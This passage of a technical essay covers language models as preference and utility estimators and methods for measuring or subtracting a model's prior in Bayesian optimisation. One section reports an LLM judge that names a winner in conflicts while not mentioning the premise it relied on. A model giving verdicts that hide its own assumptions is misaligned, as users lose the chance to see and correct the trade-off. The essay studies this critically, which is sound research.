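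More information about the person doesn't reliably fix this. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) gave models either basic demographic facts about 430 people or those facts plus a personal history and a written profile. On an error scale from 0 to 1, the added information reduced Gemini's error by 0.047 and 0.041 in two runs and Claude's by about 0.03, but increased Mistral's by 0.015 and 0.012.

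### The rational chooser

A model may instead assume that people choose rationally. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, using 9,831 choices between gambles, such as five dollars for certain or an even chance of ten. (They are a different team from the Liu and colleagues who used GPT-3.5 to tune machine-learning models.) At least 15 people had made each choice. The researchers defined the rational choice as the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability.

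People's choices correlated at 0.48 with this benchmark. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the benchmark but only 0.61 with the person's actual choices. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were less rational but no more accurate. GPT-4 Turbo's answers fitted a mixture in which it sometimes ignored the probabilities.

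This is evidence of a belief about people, because the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what people would choose. When they asked it to predict the choices of monkeys, its predictions were less rational and closer to what the human participants had chosen, so the model could represent a less rational chooser but did not predict that people would be one. Alternatively, the model may predict people's choices partly by working out what it would choose itself. When the researchers asked for the model's own choice, the correlation with expected value was almost as high, at 0.90.

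For a utility estimator, inferring preferences from choices matters more than predicting choices from preferences. Liu and colleagues had models rank 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking, and both were close to the ranking that follows from assuming the chooser is rational. A human assistant would therefore tend to make the same assumption about the engineer.

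The assumption can make an estimator infer too much from a slip. In the earlier example, where nine in ten engineers care mostly about accuracy, one pick of the faster design lowers w, the default's share of the estimate, from 0.90 to 0.53. Suppose the estimator treats people as twice as precise as they are, with √2 σ = 0.1 instead of 0.2. An accuracy type would then pick the faster design less than once in 200 choices, so a single pick lowers w to about 0.04. The label changes after that one pick, and the change is wrong for most of the engineers who make it.

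Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, and later work mostly examines what models choose for themselves. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that models of several families and sizes choose more rationally when they reason at length. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models sixteen questions from psychology experiments. Advanced models often gave the rational answer to questions about beliefs, such as estimating a probability, but more advanced models answered more like people on questions about preferences, such as attitudes to risk. Neither study tests how well models predict a person's choices, so it remains open whether the newest models still expect people to maximise expected value.

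### The model's own leanings

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues argue that language models have value systems of their own. They had models choose between pairs of outcomes and checked whether one utility function could explain all the choices. The fit was better for more capable models. But the outcomes were general, such as a 10 per cent fall in global poverty or the model receiving a horse, and the models were not choosing on anyone else's behalf. Consistent answers to such questions are weak evidence of how a model would trade accuracy against speed for an engineer.

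In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each buy one of the eight products on a page. They told the models that the customer had given no requirements and instructed them to choose what would suit a typical person. The researchers generated 500 pages for each of eight kinds of product, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels.

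All three models preferred cheaper products with better ratings, but they weighed price against rating differently. An extra tenth of a star offset a price increase of 28 per cent for Gemini, 35 per cent for Claude and 67 per cent for GPT-4.1. In a separate test with fixed prices and ratings, Claude bought one fitness watch 45 per cent of the time, and the others bought it about 25 per cent of the time. The instructions referred to the same typical person, so the differences must come from the models. The models could have different leanings or different beliefs about shoppers, and this experiment cannot distinguish the two.

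The effect of position is easier to classify, because nobody's preference for a stapler depends on where it appears on the page. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude about five times as likely to buy it. GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column, but Claude did not. A randomly assigned "Overall Pick" label raised a product's chance of selection from 10 per cent to between 20 and 43 per cent. That response is more defensible, because in a real shop the label may reflect quality.

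These tendencies seem to vary with the model version. Claude and GPT-4.1 behaved much the same when the researchers repeated the experiment about seven weeks later. But when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the slight bias against the top row became a bias towards it, and the most popular lamp and toilet paper changed too, so a decision maker whose wishes had not changed would have received different products.

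Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, ran a similar experiment on 12 models, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Pro. Each model chose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. When the request was only "I need a" followed by the product's name, the models leaned towards the premium version. The researchers then added a cue that suggested either indulgence or practicality. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product after an indulgent cue as after a practical one. With no cue, the rate of premium choices was 2.8 times closer to the indulgent rate than to the practical one.

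Some of the cues are evidence of what the shopper wants. If she is replacing a worn-out knife and doesn't want to overpay, the model should pick the cheaper one more often. Others are barely relevant, such as whether she pays from a gift card or a bank account, yet that cue raised premium choices by 36 per cent. People respond to such cues too. According to the theory that Sun and colleagues tested, an indulgent mood makes people notice quality more and price less. Only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and cue followed that pattern, so the models mostly reached similar choices in some other way. Larger models and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the effect.

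### Judges that add a rule

Developers often use a language model as a judge that scores or compares texts against written criteria. LILO's labelling step works this way, with the person's feedback as the criteria. Judges are useful for studying gaps because the researcher writes the criteria and knows what they leave open.

Pan and colleagues tested the gap almost in isolation. Their benchmark has five yes-or-no criteria, and in its simplest version the model sees only which response wins on each. The prompt includes the same cautious rule as before, an instruction to answer "underdetermined" when each response wins on something, and an explicit ban on weights, priorities and majority voting. Six open-weight models, running without step-by-step reasoning, made no errors on 2,566 clear wins and 289 ties. But on 1,345 conflicts, they named a winner between 9 per cent (Mistral-Small-24B) and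 81 per cent (GLM-4-9B) of the time.

To find out why, the researchers swapped the labels A and B. GLM-4-9B then switched to the other response in 766 of the 1,345 conflicts, an effect of presentation, and kept the same response in 176. Across all six models, 577 choices stayed the same after the swap, and all of them favoured the response that won on more criteria. The models had counted criteria, which gives each one equal weight. For the engineer, such an estimator would rank a classifier that is slightly more accurate, smaller and quicker to train above one that is far faster to run.

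Models that reason first almost never do this. Three of them broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgements. When the prompt contained the rule, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, reading the full text of the responses, named no winner in any of 400 conflicts. When the prompt listed the criteria but gave no rule for trading them off, it named a winner in 176 of the 400, and in 119 of those 176 it didn't mention the premise it had relied on. A recent model can therefore be trusted to follow a rule about gaps, but if it has no rule, it will often fill them without saying so.

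A judge's scores can also hide a conflict, so that no rule for conflicts applies. On pairs where four people all agreed that each response was better at something, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 judgements despite the rule. In those cases, its own scores showed one response ahead or level on every criterion. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) explains how this can happen. Criteria contain terms such as "appropriate coverage", which people understand differently, and the judge has to settle on one meaning. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's verdict on one criterion also shifts with the other criteria it scores at the same time. The engineer avoids this problem because her four outcomes are measured numbers, but the reader of news summaries in LILO's added experiment still faces it.

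### Stating the opposite preference

The most direct way to find out what filled a gap in a person's stated preferences is to record the model's default choice, then state the opposite preference in plain words and check whether the choice changes to match.

| What filled the gap | State the opposite preference | Describe a different population | Reorder the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| A belief about people | Choice follows | Choice shifts | No change |
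| A leaning of the model's own | Choice may follow only partly | Little or no change | No change |
| An effect of presentation | Effect remains, though it may shrink | No change | Choice changes |

If the model's choice follows the stated preference, its default might still have been a leaning that gives way to instructions. Whether it was a leaning matters little to the engineer once she has stated her preference, but it matters on every question she leaves open. If the choice doesn't follow, the model may just be bad at applying preferences. Stating preferences on both sides of the default helps distinguish this from a leaning, which should hold the model back in only one direction.

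Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, carried out the most careful version of this test, on medical diagnosis. A model that thinks a patient is ill with probability p can diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. If deferring is not an option, the best policy is to diagnose when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

where c_FP is the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of missing the illness. If a missed illness is four times as costly, the threshold is 0.2. The researchers asked each model for p separately from its decision, which let them work out the costs its decisions implied. A cautious decision could otherwise come from either a high estimate of p or a strong dislike of missed illness.

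They then told the model which costs to use, and measured how far the implied costs moved towards the stated ones:

progress = (b − l) / b

Here b is the base-2 logarithm of the original cost ratio divided by the target ratio, and l is the same quantity computed with the ratio after the instruction. Suppose the model's decisions imply that a missed illness is 8 times as bad as a false alarm, and the user says it is only twice as bad. Then b is 2. If the model's new decisions imply a ratio of 4, l is 1 and progress is 0.5. Progress of 1 means that the model adopted the user's costs exactly.

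The implied costs usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. They moved away from the target in 12.5 per cent of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and in 25 per cent with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 moved the wrong way most often, and Llama 4 Scout was the most likely to overshoot. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was the most likely to fall short, which is consistent with a persistent bias towards its own priors. Overshooting and moving the wrong way look more like trouble using the numbers. All four set-ups date from 2025, so current models may do better.

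The original costs were not very stable either. When the researchers added the model's own estimate of p to the prompt, which gave it no new information, it deferred less often and its decisions implied different costs. The models also could not describe their own trade-offs well. The costs they reported accounted for 24 to 60 per cent of their decisions, while the costs inferred from their choices accounted for 61 to 82 per cent.

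Allouah and colleagues ran a simpler test by adding one sentence, "The user is price sensitive", to a prompt that already told the model to ignore position. A 10 per cent price cut had raised the odds of a purchase by 20 to 24 per cent, depending on the model, and with the added sentence it raised them by 81 to 165 per cent. The "Overall Pick" label lost nearly all its influence on Claude and GPT-4.1. One sentence can therefore override much of a model's default, although this one only strengthened an existing preference for lower prices. A prompt describing a shopper who wanted the most expensive stapler would be a harder test. Claude and GPT-4.1 still favoured the top row, as one would expect of an effect of presentation.

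Where a stated wish conflicts with a social norm, models may give the wish much less weight. *Whose Norms?* (2026) presents scenarios in which a person's preference goes against a custom of their culture. On average, the models favoured the preference in 24.4 per cent of cases when little was at stake and 23.5 per cent when the preference was strong. A utility estimator should register how strong a preference is, so this lack of response is worrying. But a model might reasonably judge that someone should follow a custom of hospitality and still correctly estimate that they don't want to. To separate the judgement from the estimate, the researchers would have to ask the same models which option the person would like better.

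### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave, and both want the models to fill some gaps in what a person says. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks the model to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. When a request is unclear, the model should weigh the downsides of a wrong assumption against those of asking. Usually it should attempt the task, state its assumptions where feasible, and give an answer that is easy to change if they prove wrong. GPT-6.1-sol fell short of that standard in the 119 verdicts where it didn't mention its premise.

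In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, to pay attention to standards that people leave unstated, and to respect their right to decide matters that are theirs to decide. On long tasks, where waiting for an answer can waste time, Anthropic suggests that Claude keep working while finding a way to ask a person, or making its choices clear and reversible.

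Neither company tells the model to use its own tastes, but neither says whether it should fill in an unstated trade-off with the typical person's tastes or with something more neutral. Both rely on the person being able to see the assumption and object to it. A pairwise label doesn't show the assumption, so the person can't object. If LILO's labeller could answer "her words don't settle this" and name the missing trade-off, LILO could ask the engineer about it in the next round of questions.

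## Can the model's prior be measured and subtracted?

The first version of *LILO* suggested calibration as a remedy for bias, but the word has two meanings. It can mean matching confidence to frequency, as when it rains on 70 per cent of the days to which a weather forecaster gave a 70 per cent chance of rain. It can also mean removing an error in one direction, as when a cook resets a kitchen scale that reads 20 grams with nothing on it. A utility estimator can be well calibrated in the first sense and still need calibration in the second.

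Suppose again that nine in ten engineers care mostly about accuracy and would prefer design A to design B. Before any feedback, an estimator gives every engineer a 90 per cent chance of preferring A. It is right for about 900 of every thousand engineers, so its confidence matches how often it is right. But the engineer in this example cares mostly about speed. The estimator is wrong about her preference between A and B, and between every other pair with the same trade-off, because it always overestimates how much she cares about accuracy.

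Adjusting the estimator's confidence would not help her. The log-odds of a label are ln(P(A)/P(B)), which is positive when the estimator favours A. A common way to correct overconfidence is to divide all log-odds by a positive constant. A 90 per cent chance of A gives log-odds of 2.2, and dividing by two gives 1.1, or a 75 per cent chance of A. Division never changes the sign, so changing the label requires subtracting something from the log-odds instead.

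*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses two measures for models that judge chatbot answers. The researchers rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature. Skew is how often the model favours the rewritten version, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the majority of human judges. Some skew is fine, because people may like the feature too. But the standard for each measure comes from groups of people, so a model could meet both standards and still be wrong about someone with unusual tastes.

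### Asking for the same label without the feedback

The simplest way to measure the prior is to ask for the same label twice, with the engineer's feedback and without it. Suppose the log-odds are 1.5 without feedback (an 82 per cent chance of A) and 0.4 with it (60 per cent). The feedback has contributed −1.1. For an estimator that follows Bayes' rule,

log-odds with feedback = log-odds without feedback + ln( P(feedback | she prefers A) / P(feedback | she prefers B) )

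so a contribution of −1.1 means that someone who prefers B was three times as likely to give this feedback as someone who prefers A. If the estimator doesn't follow Bayes' rule, the difference still shows how far the feedback moved it.

A prompt that leaves out the person's feedback needs something in its place. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) uses content-free inputs such as "N/A", an empty string and a marker for a missing word, and averages the results. *Batch Calibration* (2023) shows that a model may treat such placeholders as content. One task was to judge whether a sentence answered a question. With "N/A" in place of both, the model leaned towards yes, probably because the two matched. If LILO's summary of the engineer's goals were "N/A", the model might likewise treat it as meaning that she had no preferences.

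Deleting the feedback can also change the instruction to use it. In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) separated the effect of the content from the effect of the instruction, for questions about a passage of text. They either replaced the passage with one from another example, or replaced the instruction to use the passage with an instruction to ignore it. When the passage contradicted a fact the model had memorised, changing the passage moved the log-odds between the passage's answer and the memorised one 7.3 times as far as changing the instruction did, in the median of six models.

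Substituting another engineer's feedback would be a poor way to measure the engineer's baseline. Unlike a passage about another subject, which contains nothing relevant to the question, the substitute would contain the other engineer's preferences. An experimenter would have to average over many engineers, and the average would depend on which engineers were included.

### Reversing the feedback or hiding the names

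Another way to measure the prior is to describe a person who wants the opposite. If the engineer's feedback lowers the log-odds by 1.1, from 1.5 to 0.4, the opposite feedback should raise them by 1.1, from 1.5 to 2.6. The average of 0.4 and 2.6 is 1.5, which is the prior. If the average differs from the measurement without feedback, either the model responds more strongly to one of the two people or it inferred something from the placeholder.

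In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested personalised reward models, which score chatbot answers for a particular user. The prompt contained pairs of answers, with the user's choice in each pair labelled "chosen" and the other answer "rejected". The researchers swapped these labels so that the prompt described a user with the opposite preferences. On average, 86 per cent of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same.

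This may not be a very strong prior, though it looks like one. The models were small, with about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and on two of the three datasets their accuracy on new pairs was only 51 to 56 per cent. In training, adding the user's past choices had raised one model's accuracy from 48 to 97 per cent, so the models did use the examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that they relied on shortcuts, such as the questions a user had asked before. The reversal would not change such a model's predictions, even if it had no prior about which answers were good.

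Their remedy stores each user's choices in a small set of the model's weights. In their analysis of a simplified model, reversing the choices exactly reverses their effect on the score, so averaging the scores from the original and reversed choices would recover the prior. With this method, reversing the choices changed 78 per cent of the correct predictions, compared with 14 per cent without it. Accuracy also rose, from 53 to 75 per cent for the smaller model on one dataset.

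Giving the outcomes neutral names, as suggested earlier, also works for a single label. Suppose the log-odds in favour of A are 0.4 when the prompt names accuracy and speed, and −0.5 when it calls them y_1 and y_2. The names then contribute 0.9, even after the engineer's feedback. This difference shows how much the model's initial assumption still affects the label, whereas asking without feedback shows the assumption itself.

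### Recovering a whole distribution

One label shows only which option the model's prior favors in one pair. To learn whether the prior assigns non-negligible probability to engineers who care mostly about speed, we need its distribution over possible weights. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) recover such distributions from a chain of guesses.

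In their lifespan example, the prompt gives a man's current age, and GPT-4 predicts the age at which he will die. If it predicts 80, the program draws a new current age at random between 1 and 80 and asks again in a new prompt. After enough rounds, the starting age no longer matters and the predictions follow the model's prior over lifespans. This procedure is a form of Gibbs sampling, which alternates between drawing a hypothesis given the data and drawing data given the hypothesis.

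The researchers ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each quantity. GPT-4's most common predictions matched people's for all six everyday quantities tested, including film running times and cake baking times. The researchers also checked whether the recovered priors explained GPT-4's other answers, using its judgements about whether a protein switches a gene on or off. When the protein could switch the gene on, the recovered prior predicted those judgements with a typical error of 0.19, compared with 0.21 for a prior that treated all strengths as equally likely. When it could switch the gene off, the recovered prior had a slightly larger error (0.27 compared with 0.26), but its predictions correlated better with the judgements. These results are only modest evidence that the method finds the prior the model uses.

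For the engineer's problem, the program could prompt the model with a few choices between designs and have it estimate how much weight the chooser gives accuracy. The program would then simulate new choices by someone with that weight, use them in the next prompt, and repeat. If none of the 100 chains ended at a low weight on accuracy, the model would probably need a lot of feedback before it estimated that this engineer cared mostly about speed. The test would take 1,200 queries and need only the model's text output.

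The method assumes that the model answers by sampling from its beliefs. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) distinguishes this from deterministic behaviour, in which the model always gives its single most likely answer. Deterministic answers can make the model's prior look much narrower than it is.

Asking the model for its prior is quick, but the stated prior may not be the one it uses. *AutoElicit* (2024) tests this by fitting a simple model to the language model's predictions and comparing the result with the stated prior. For a utility estimator, one could have it label many pairs without feedback and find the weights that best explain its labels.

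### Subtracting a share of the prior

Once we have measured the prior, we can subtract a share α of it:

corrected log-odds = log-odds with feedback − α × log-odds without feedback

For A and B, this is 0.4 − 1.5α. The label changes to B once α exceeds 0.4/1.5, or about 0.27. With α = 1, only the feedback's contribution of −1.1 remains, which gives B a 75 per cent chance.

Contextual calibration, the method in *Calibrate Before Use*, makes the full subtraction. It divides the probability of each answer by its probability under the content-free input, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Here A gets 0.60/0.82 = 0.73 and B gets 0.40/0.18 = 2.2, so after rescaling B again has 75 per cent. The method was meant to correct errors that depend on the format of the prompt and the order of its examples. Neither carries information about the right answer, so removing their whole effect loses nothing.

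A utility estimator's prior, by contrast, contains useful knowledge. Suppose two designs differ only in training time, which the engineer has never mentioned. The model favours the quicker one with log-odds of 3.0, a probability of about 95 per cent, and her feedback doesn't change this. Subtracting the full prior leaves log-odds of 0, so the labeller would have to choose at random. Most of LILO's labels concern pairs she never discussed, and many of them would become noise.

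Subtracting only 0.27 of the prior would leave the quicker design with a 90 per cent chance. But that share is barely enough to change the label for A and B, and another pair might need far more. If a pair's log-odds were 3.0 without feedback and 2.0 with it, the label would change only if α, the share subtracted, exceeded 0.67.

The subtraction might also be a mistake. It is justified if the 1.5 reflects the model's own leaning, or if the model gives a fair forecast too much influence, but not if the forecast is fair and the engineer's evidence against it is weak. The log-odds by themselves don't show which is the case.

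### Amplifying the feedback instead

Context-aware decoding, from *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023), avoids the problem with silent feedback. Its authors designed it for models that ignore the text they are given and answer from memory. With the engineer's feedback as the text, the formula is

p̃(y) ∝ p(y | feedback) × [ p(y | feedback) / p(y) ]^α

where y is a possible answer, p(y) its probability without the feedback, and p̃(y) its corrected probability. In log-odds, the result is

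log-odds without feedback + (1 + α) × contribution of the feedback

For A and B this is 1.5 − 1.1(1 + α), so the label changes once α exceeds about 0.36. If the feedback contributes nothing, the log-odds do not change.

| Log-odds without and with feedback | Subtract half the prior | Subtract all of it | Context-aware, α = 0.5 | Context-aware, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 0.4 (feedback favours B) | −0.35 | −1.1 | −0.15 | −0.7 |
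| 1.5, 1.5 (feedback is silent) | 0.75 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5, 2.0 (feedback favours A) | 1.25 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.5 |

Context-aware decoding leaves the prior at full strength and counts the feedback 1 + α times, so it suits an estimator that updates too little. If a model updates half as much as Bayes' rule requires, α = 1 corrects it exactly. If it already updates by the right amount, α = 1 counts every remark twice, including the engineer's mistakes. If it ignores the feedback, no value of α will help, because there is no difference to amplify. The method also doesn't fix a wrong default on questions the engineer hasn't addressed.

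*Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to personalisation. The method scales the difference between a model's predictions with and without a fact about the user, such as "I am a toddler", to make an explanation more or less personal. This controls how strongly the fact affects the text but doesn't establish the right strength.

### Choosing the strength automatically

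A fixed α applies the same strength of correction to every answer. AdaCAD, an adaptive version that *CoCoA* (2025) describes, amplifies the text's effect more where the text changes the prediction more. It sets α at each word to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions with and without the text, which measures how much the two distributions differ and ranges from 0 to 1 when calculated with base-2 logarithms.

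It would barely change the engineer's result. The distributions are 82 and 18 per cent without her feedback and 60 and 40 per cent with it, a divergence of only about 0.04. The log-odds would fall from 0.40 to 0.35, and the label would still be A.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, point out that such methods assume the text is right. Their method, Adaptive Regime Routing, also allows for misleading text. If the model is more confident with the text than without it, the method amplifies the text's effect. Otherwise, it moves the answer back towards the prior.

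That rule would work against the engineer. Her feedback has lowered the model's confidence from 82 to 60 per cent, so the method would move the log-odds slightly back towards the prior, from 0.40 to about 0.45. The more confident source may well be the better one when a passage and a model disagree about the capital of France, but the engineer knows more about her own preferences than the model does, so her feedback has to overcome even a confident prior.

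### What happened when researchers tried it

The best evidence on these methods comes from question answering. Lee and colleagues tested six models on passages that contradicted what the models had memorised and on ordinary passages that agreed with it. They also introduced factorised contrastive decoding, which amplifies the effects of the passage and the instruction separately. It gives the instruction a strength of 1.0 and the passage 0.5, because the instruction matters mainly when the passage conflicts with what the model memorised. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, compared with no correction.

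| Method | Contradictory passages | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | +7.8 | −2.1 |
| AdaCAD | +3.2 | +0.1 |
| Factorised contrastive decoding | +7.2 | +0.8 |

On ordinary passages, context-aware decoding changed 7.1 per cent of the answers that had been correct into wrong ones, compared with 3.7 per cent for the factorised method. Separating the two effects therefore roughly halved this harm while keeping nearly all of the benefit.

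Jiang and colleagues found much worse results for context-aware decoding. The method is meant for cases where the model's memory is wrong and the text is right, but in those cases it reduced the share of exactly correct answers on all four main models, from 60 to 22 per cent for Llama 3 8B. Much of the damage was to the wording. Some answers ran on too long, and others stopped early, so that "Greenland shark" became "Greenland". Lee and colleagues may have seen less of this because they used models trained to follow instructions and filtered out unlikely words.

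A utility estimator that outputs a single-letter label would avoid those failures, because one letter can't run on or stop early. But the correction could still push the label the wrong way. When the text was wrong and the model's memory was right, the four models gave the right answer only 1 to 5 per cent of the time without any correction, and context-aware decoding lowered that rate further. Adaptive Regime Routing raised it to between 16 and 33 per cent. The engineer might similarly make a careless remark that she would take back if asked, and amplifying it would make the label worse.

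### Rejecting what the answers rule out

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) limits the prior's influence without subtracting it. Its system asks questions to find out what a person has in mind. A language model proposes hypotheses, then estimates how likely each of the person's earlier answers would be if a given hypothesis were true. The system rejects a hypothesis if any of these probabilities is below 0.2, and gives the remaining ones equal weight. The prior still affects which hypotheses the model proposes, but even a hypothesis with a high prior probability is rejected if it contradicts an answer.

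Language models can propose candidates that contradict earlier answers. In one game of 20 Questions, the answers had established that the person was male, but GPT-4o-mini still listed Rosa Parks and Angela Davis as candidates, and the filter removed both.

With GPT-4o, the full system identified 93 per cent of animals, 86 per cent of celebrities and 64 per cent of miscellaneous things. Without the filter, it identified 25, 52 and 19 per cent. Simply prompting GPT-4o to ask questions did better than the unfiltered system on animals (45 per cent) and things (34 per cent), so choosing questions carefully was of little use when the beliefs behind them did not reflect the answers.

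The researchers also tried the system on film preferences. They turned the ratings of 200 real users into written profiles, and a second model answered five multiple-choice questions as each user. The system then recommended ten films, which the second model rated against the profile. Its recommendations scored higher than those from simple prompting. But the experiment did not test the system without the filter, and the ratings came from a language model rather than the users.

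The filter works better for facts than for preferences. In the earlier example, an engineer who cares mostly about accuracy still picks the faster design about 10 per cent of the time. That is below the filter's cutoff of 0.2, so one such choice would permanently eliminate the correct hypothesis.

The filter can also be too lenient. Suppose one hypothesis gives each of ten answers a probability of 0.3, and another gives each a probability of 0.8. By Bayes' rule, the answers favour the second by a factor of about 18,000, but the filter keeps both and weights them equally. Multiplying the probabilities would solve both problems, but the result would depend more heavily on the model's estimates of how people answer.

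### Access to probabilities, and tests on preferences

Most subtraction methods need the probability of every possible next word, which many commercial models don't provide. The table lists what each method requires and where researchers have tested it.

| Method | What it needs from the model | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated in-context learning | Text | Everyday quantities, causes, forecasts |
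| Reversing a user's choices | A score for each answer | Personalised reward models |
| Contextual calibration | Probabilities of the possible answers | Classification, recall of facts |
| Context-aware decoding, AdaCAD, Adaptive Regime Routing, factorised contrastive decoding | Probabilities of all next words | Mainly question answering |
| Context Steering | Probabilities of all next words | Personalised text |
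| Filtering in BED-LLM | Text, and probabilities of answers where available | 20 Questions, film preferences |

Reward models and film recommendations come closest to utility estimation. Nobody seems to have tested subtraction on an estimator like LILO's.

Pairwise labels make such a test easier, because an experimenter can estimate the log-odds by asking for the same label many times. If the true chance of A is 60 per cent, 100 repetitions give the log-odds with a standard error of about 0.2. The five repetitions in the first version of *LILO* would give an error of about 0.9, which is too large to distinguish log-odds of 0.4 from 1.5 reliably. If a model gives the same label all 100 times, the experimenter learns only that the log-odds are large.

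Even with exact log-odds, we would still have to choose α. The right value depends on how well the prior fits this engineer, which we can judge only from her own comparisons or the prior's record of successful predictions.

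## Can the weight on the model's prior follow its track record?

A prior has a track record only if someone measures what it predicted. The engineer's trials measure how fast each classifier runs, so an optimiser could compare a language model's predictions of speed with the results and weight the model's prior accordingly. Several methods adjust a prior's weight during a search, and nearly all of them apply to predictions about f, which maps designs to outcomes. The simplest methods reduce the prior's weight after every trial regardless of its track record, on the assumption that the data will soon be more reliable than the prior.

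### Fading on a schedule

Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *πBO*, let a person say where the best option probably lies, in the form of a probability distribution π(x) over the options. The optimiser then scores each option by

A(x) × π(x)^(β/n)

where A(x) is the ordinary acquisition value, n is the number of the current trial, and β expresses how much the person trusts the prior. Suppose the prior makes one option ten times as probable as another, and β is 10. At trial 10 the exponent is 1, so the preference still counts tenfold. At trial 100 the exponent is 0.1, and the preference counts only 1.26-fold. At trial 1 it counts ten-billion-fold, so the earliest choices follow the prior almost regardless of the data.

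Hvarfner and colleagues set β to a tenth of the planned number of trials. If the engineer planned 48 trials, β would be 4.8, and a tenfold preference would count as about ninefold at trial 5, 2.5-fold at trial 12 and 1.26-fold at trial 48.

Good priors helped πBO a great deal. In one image-classification task, with priors centred on published default settings, πBO did better after 4 trials than ordinary Bayesian optimisation after 50. The researchers also tried a deliberately wrong prior, a narrow peak in the worst part of the search space. Over 100 trials, πBO recovered and came about as close to the best value as an ordinary optimiser did. A higher β generally improved results with good priors but slowed recovery from bad ones.

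They also prove that, with expected improvement as the acquisition rule, the worst-case loss at trial n is at most C times the loss without a prior, where

C = (max π / min π)^(β/n)

The exponent shrinks towards zero, so C approaches 1 and even a bad prior stops mattering in the long run. In the short run the bound is very loose. Suppose there are six settings, each with a bell-shaped prior that peaks in the middle of its range and has a standard deviation of a quarter of the range, the width used in the image-classification task. The centre of the search space is then e¹², or about 163,000, times as probable as a corner. With 50 planned trials, C is about 163,000 at trial 5 and 3.3 at trial 50. The actual losses were far smaller, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee to someone who can run only a few trials.

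The schedule also reduces the prior's weight at the same rate whether the prior is right or wrong. Hvarfner and colleagues warn that if β is high relative to the number of trials, the method could reinforce a user's beliefs, because it would find improvements only where the user expected them.

### A language model as the source of the prior

Chang, Azvar and colleagues (2025), in *LLINBO*, tried πBO with a language model in place of the person. They described the problem to the model, showed it the initial results, and asked how likely each of 100 random points was to be the best. They then smoothed the answers into a prior. In another version, the model supplied a new prior at every trial. On two standard test functions, both versions did worse than the paper's own methods, and Chang and colleagues call πBO's performance "unstable and unreliable".

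This is weak evidence against πBO. Chang and colleagues set β to a hundredth of the number of trials instead of a tenth. With 20 trials, β was 0.2 instead of 2, so at trial 1 a tenfold preference in the prior multiplied an option's relative score by 1.6 instead of 100. The prior had so little influence that too much trust in the language model is unlikely to explain the bad result.

The acquisition rule, the upper confidence bound, may also have caused trouble. It scores each option by adding a margin for uncertainty to its predicted value. Neither test function rises above zero, so this score can be negative, and multiplying a negative score by a larger number lowers it. The prior could then have steered the search away from the points it favoured. Hvarfner and colleagues avoid this by first subtracting the best value found so far, which makes the score of any promising point positive. Chang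 and colleagues do not mention this step in their account of the comparison.

### Testing each suggestion against the data

In each LLINBO trial, the language model suggests one design and a Gaussian process suggests another. Chang and colleagues compare three ways of combining them.

LLINBO-Transient uses a schedule. At trial t it follows the Gaussian process with probability t²/T, where T is the planned number of trials, and otherwise follows the language model. With 48 trials, the chance of following the language model is 98 per cent at trial 1, 48 per cent at trial 5 and zero from trial 7. The engineer would train about four of the language model's suggestions.

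LLINBO-Justify calculates the acquisition value of the model's suggestion and rejects the suggestion if that value is too far below the best one available. The allowed gap at trial t is proportional to 1/t, so at trial 10 it is a tenth of its original size.

LLINBO-Constrained tests whether the suggested design might beat the highest value that the Gaussian process currently predicts for any design. It draws possible values for the suggested design from the Gaussian process and keeps those that exceed that prediction. It treats each value it keeps as a real measurement, which raises the estimates for similar designs. If no draw is high enough, it ignores the suggestion. The number of draws falls from 10,000 at trial 1 to 100 at trial 10 and 4 at trial 50, so a design with a 1 per cent chance of exceeding that prediction passes 63 per cent of the time at trial 10 but only 4 per cent at trial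 50.

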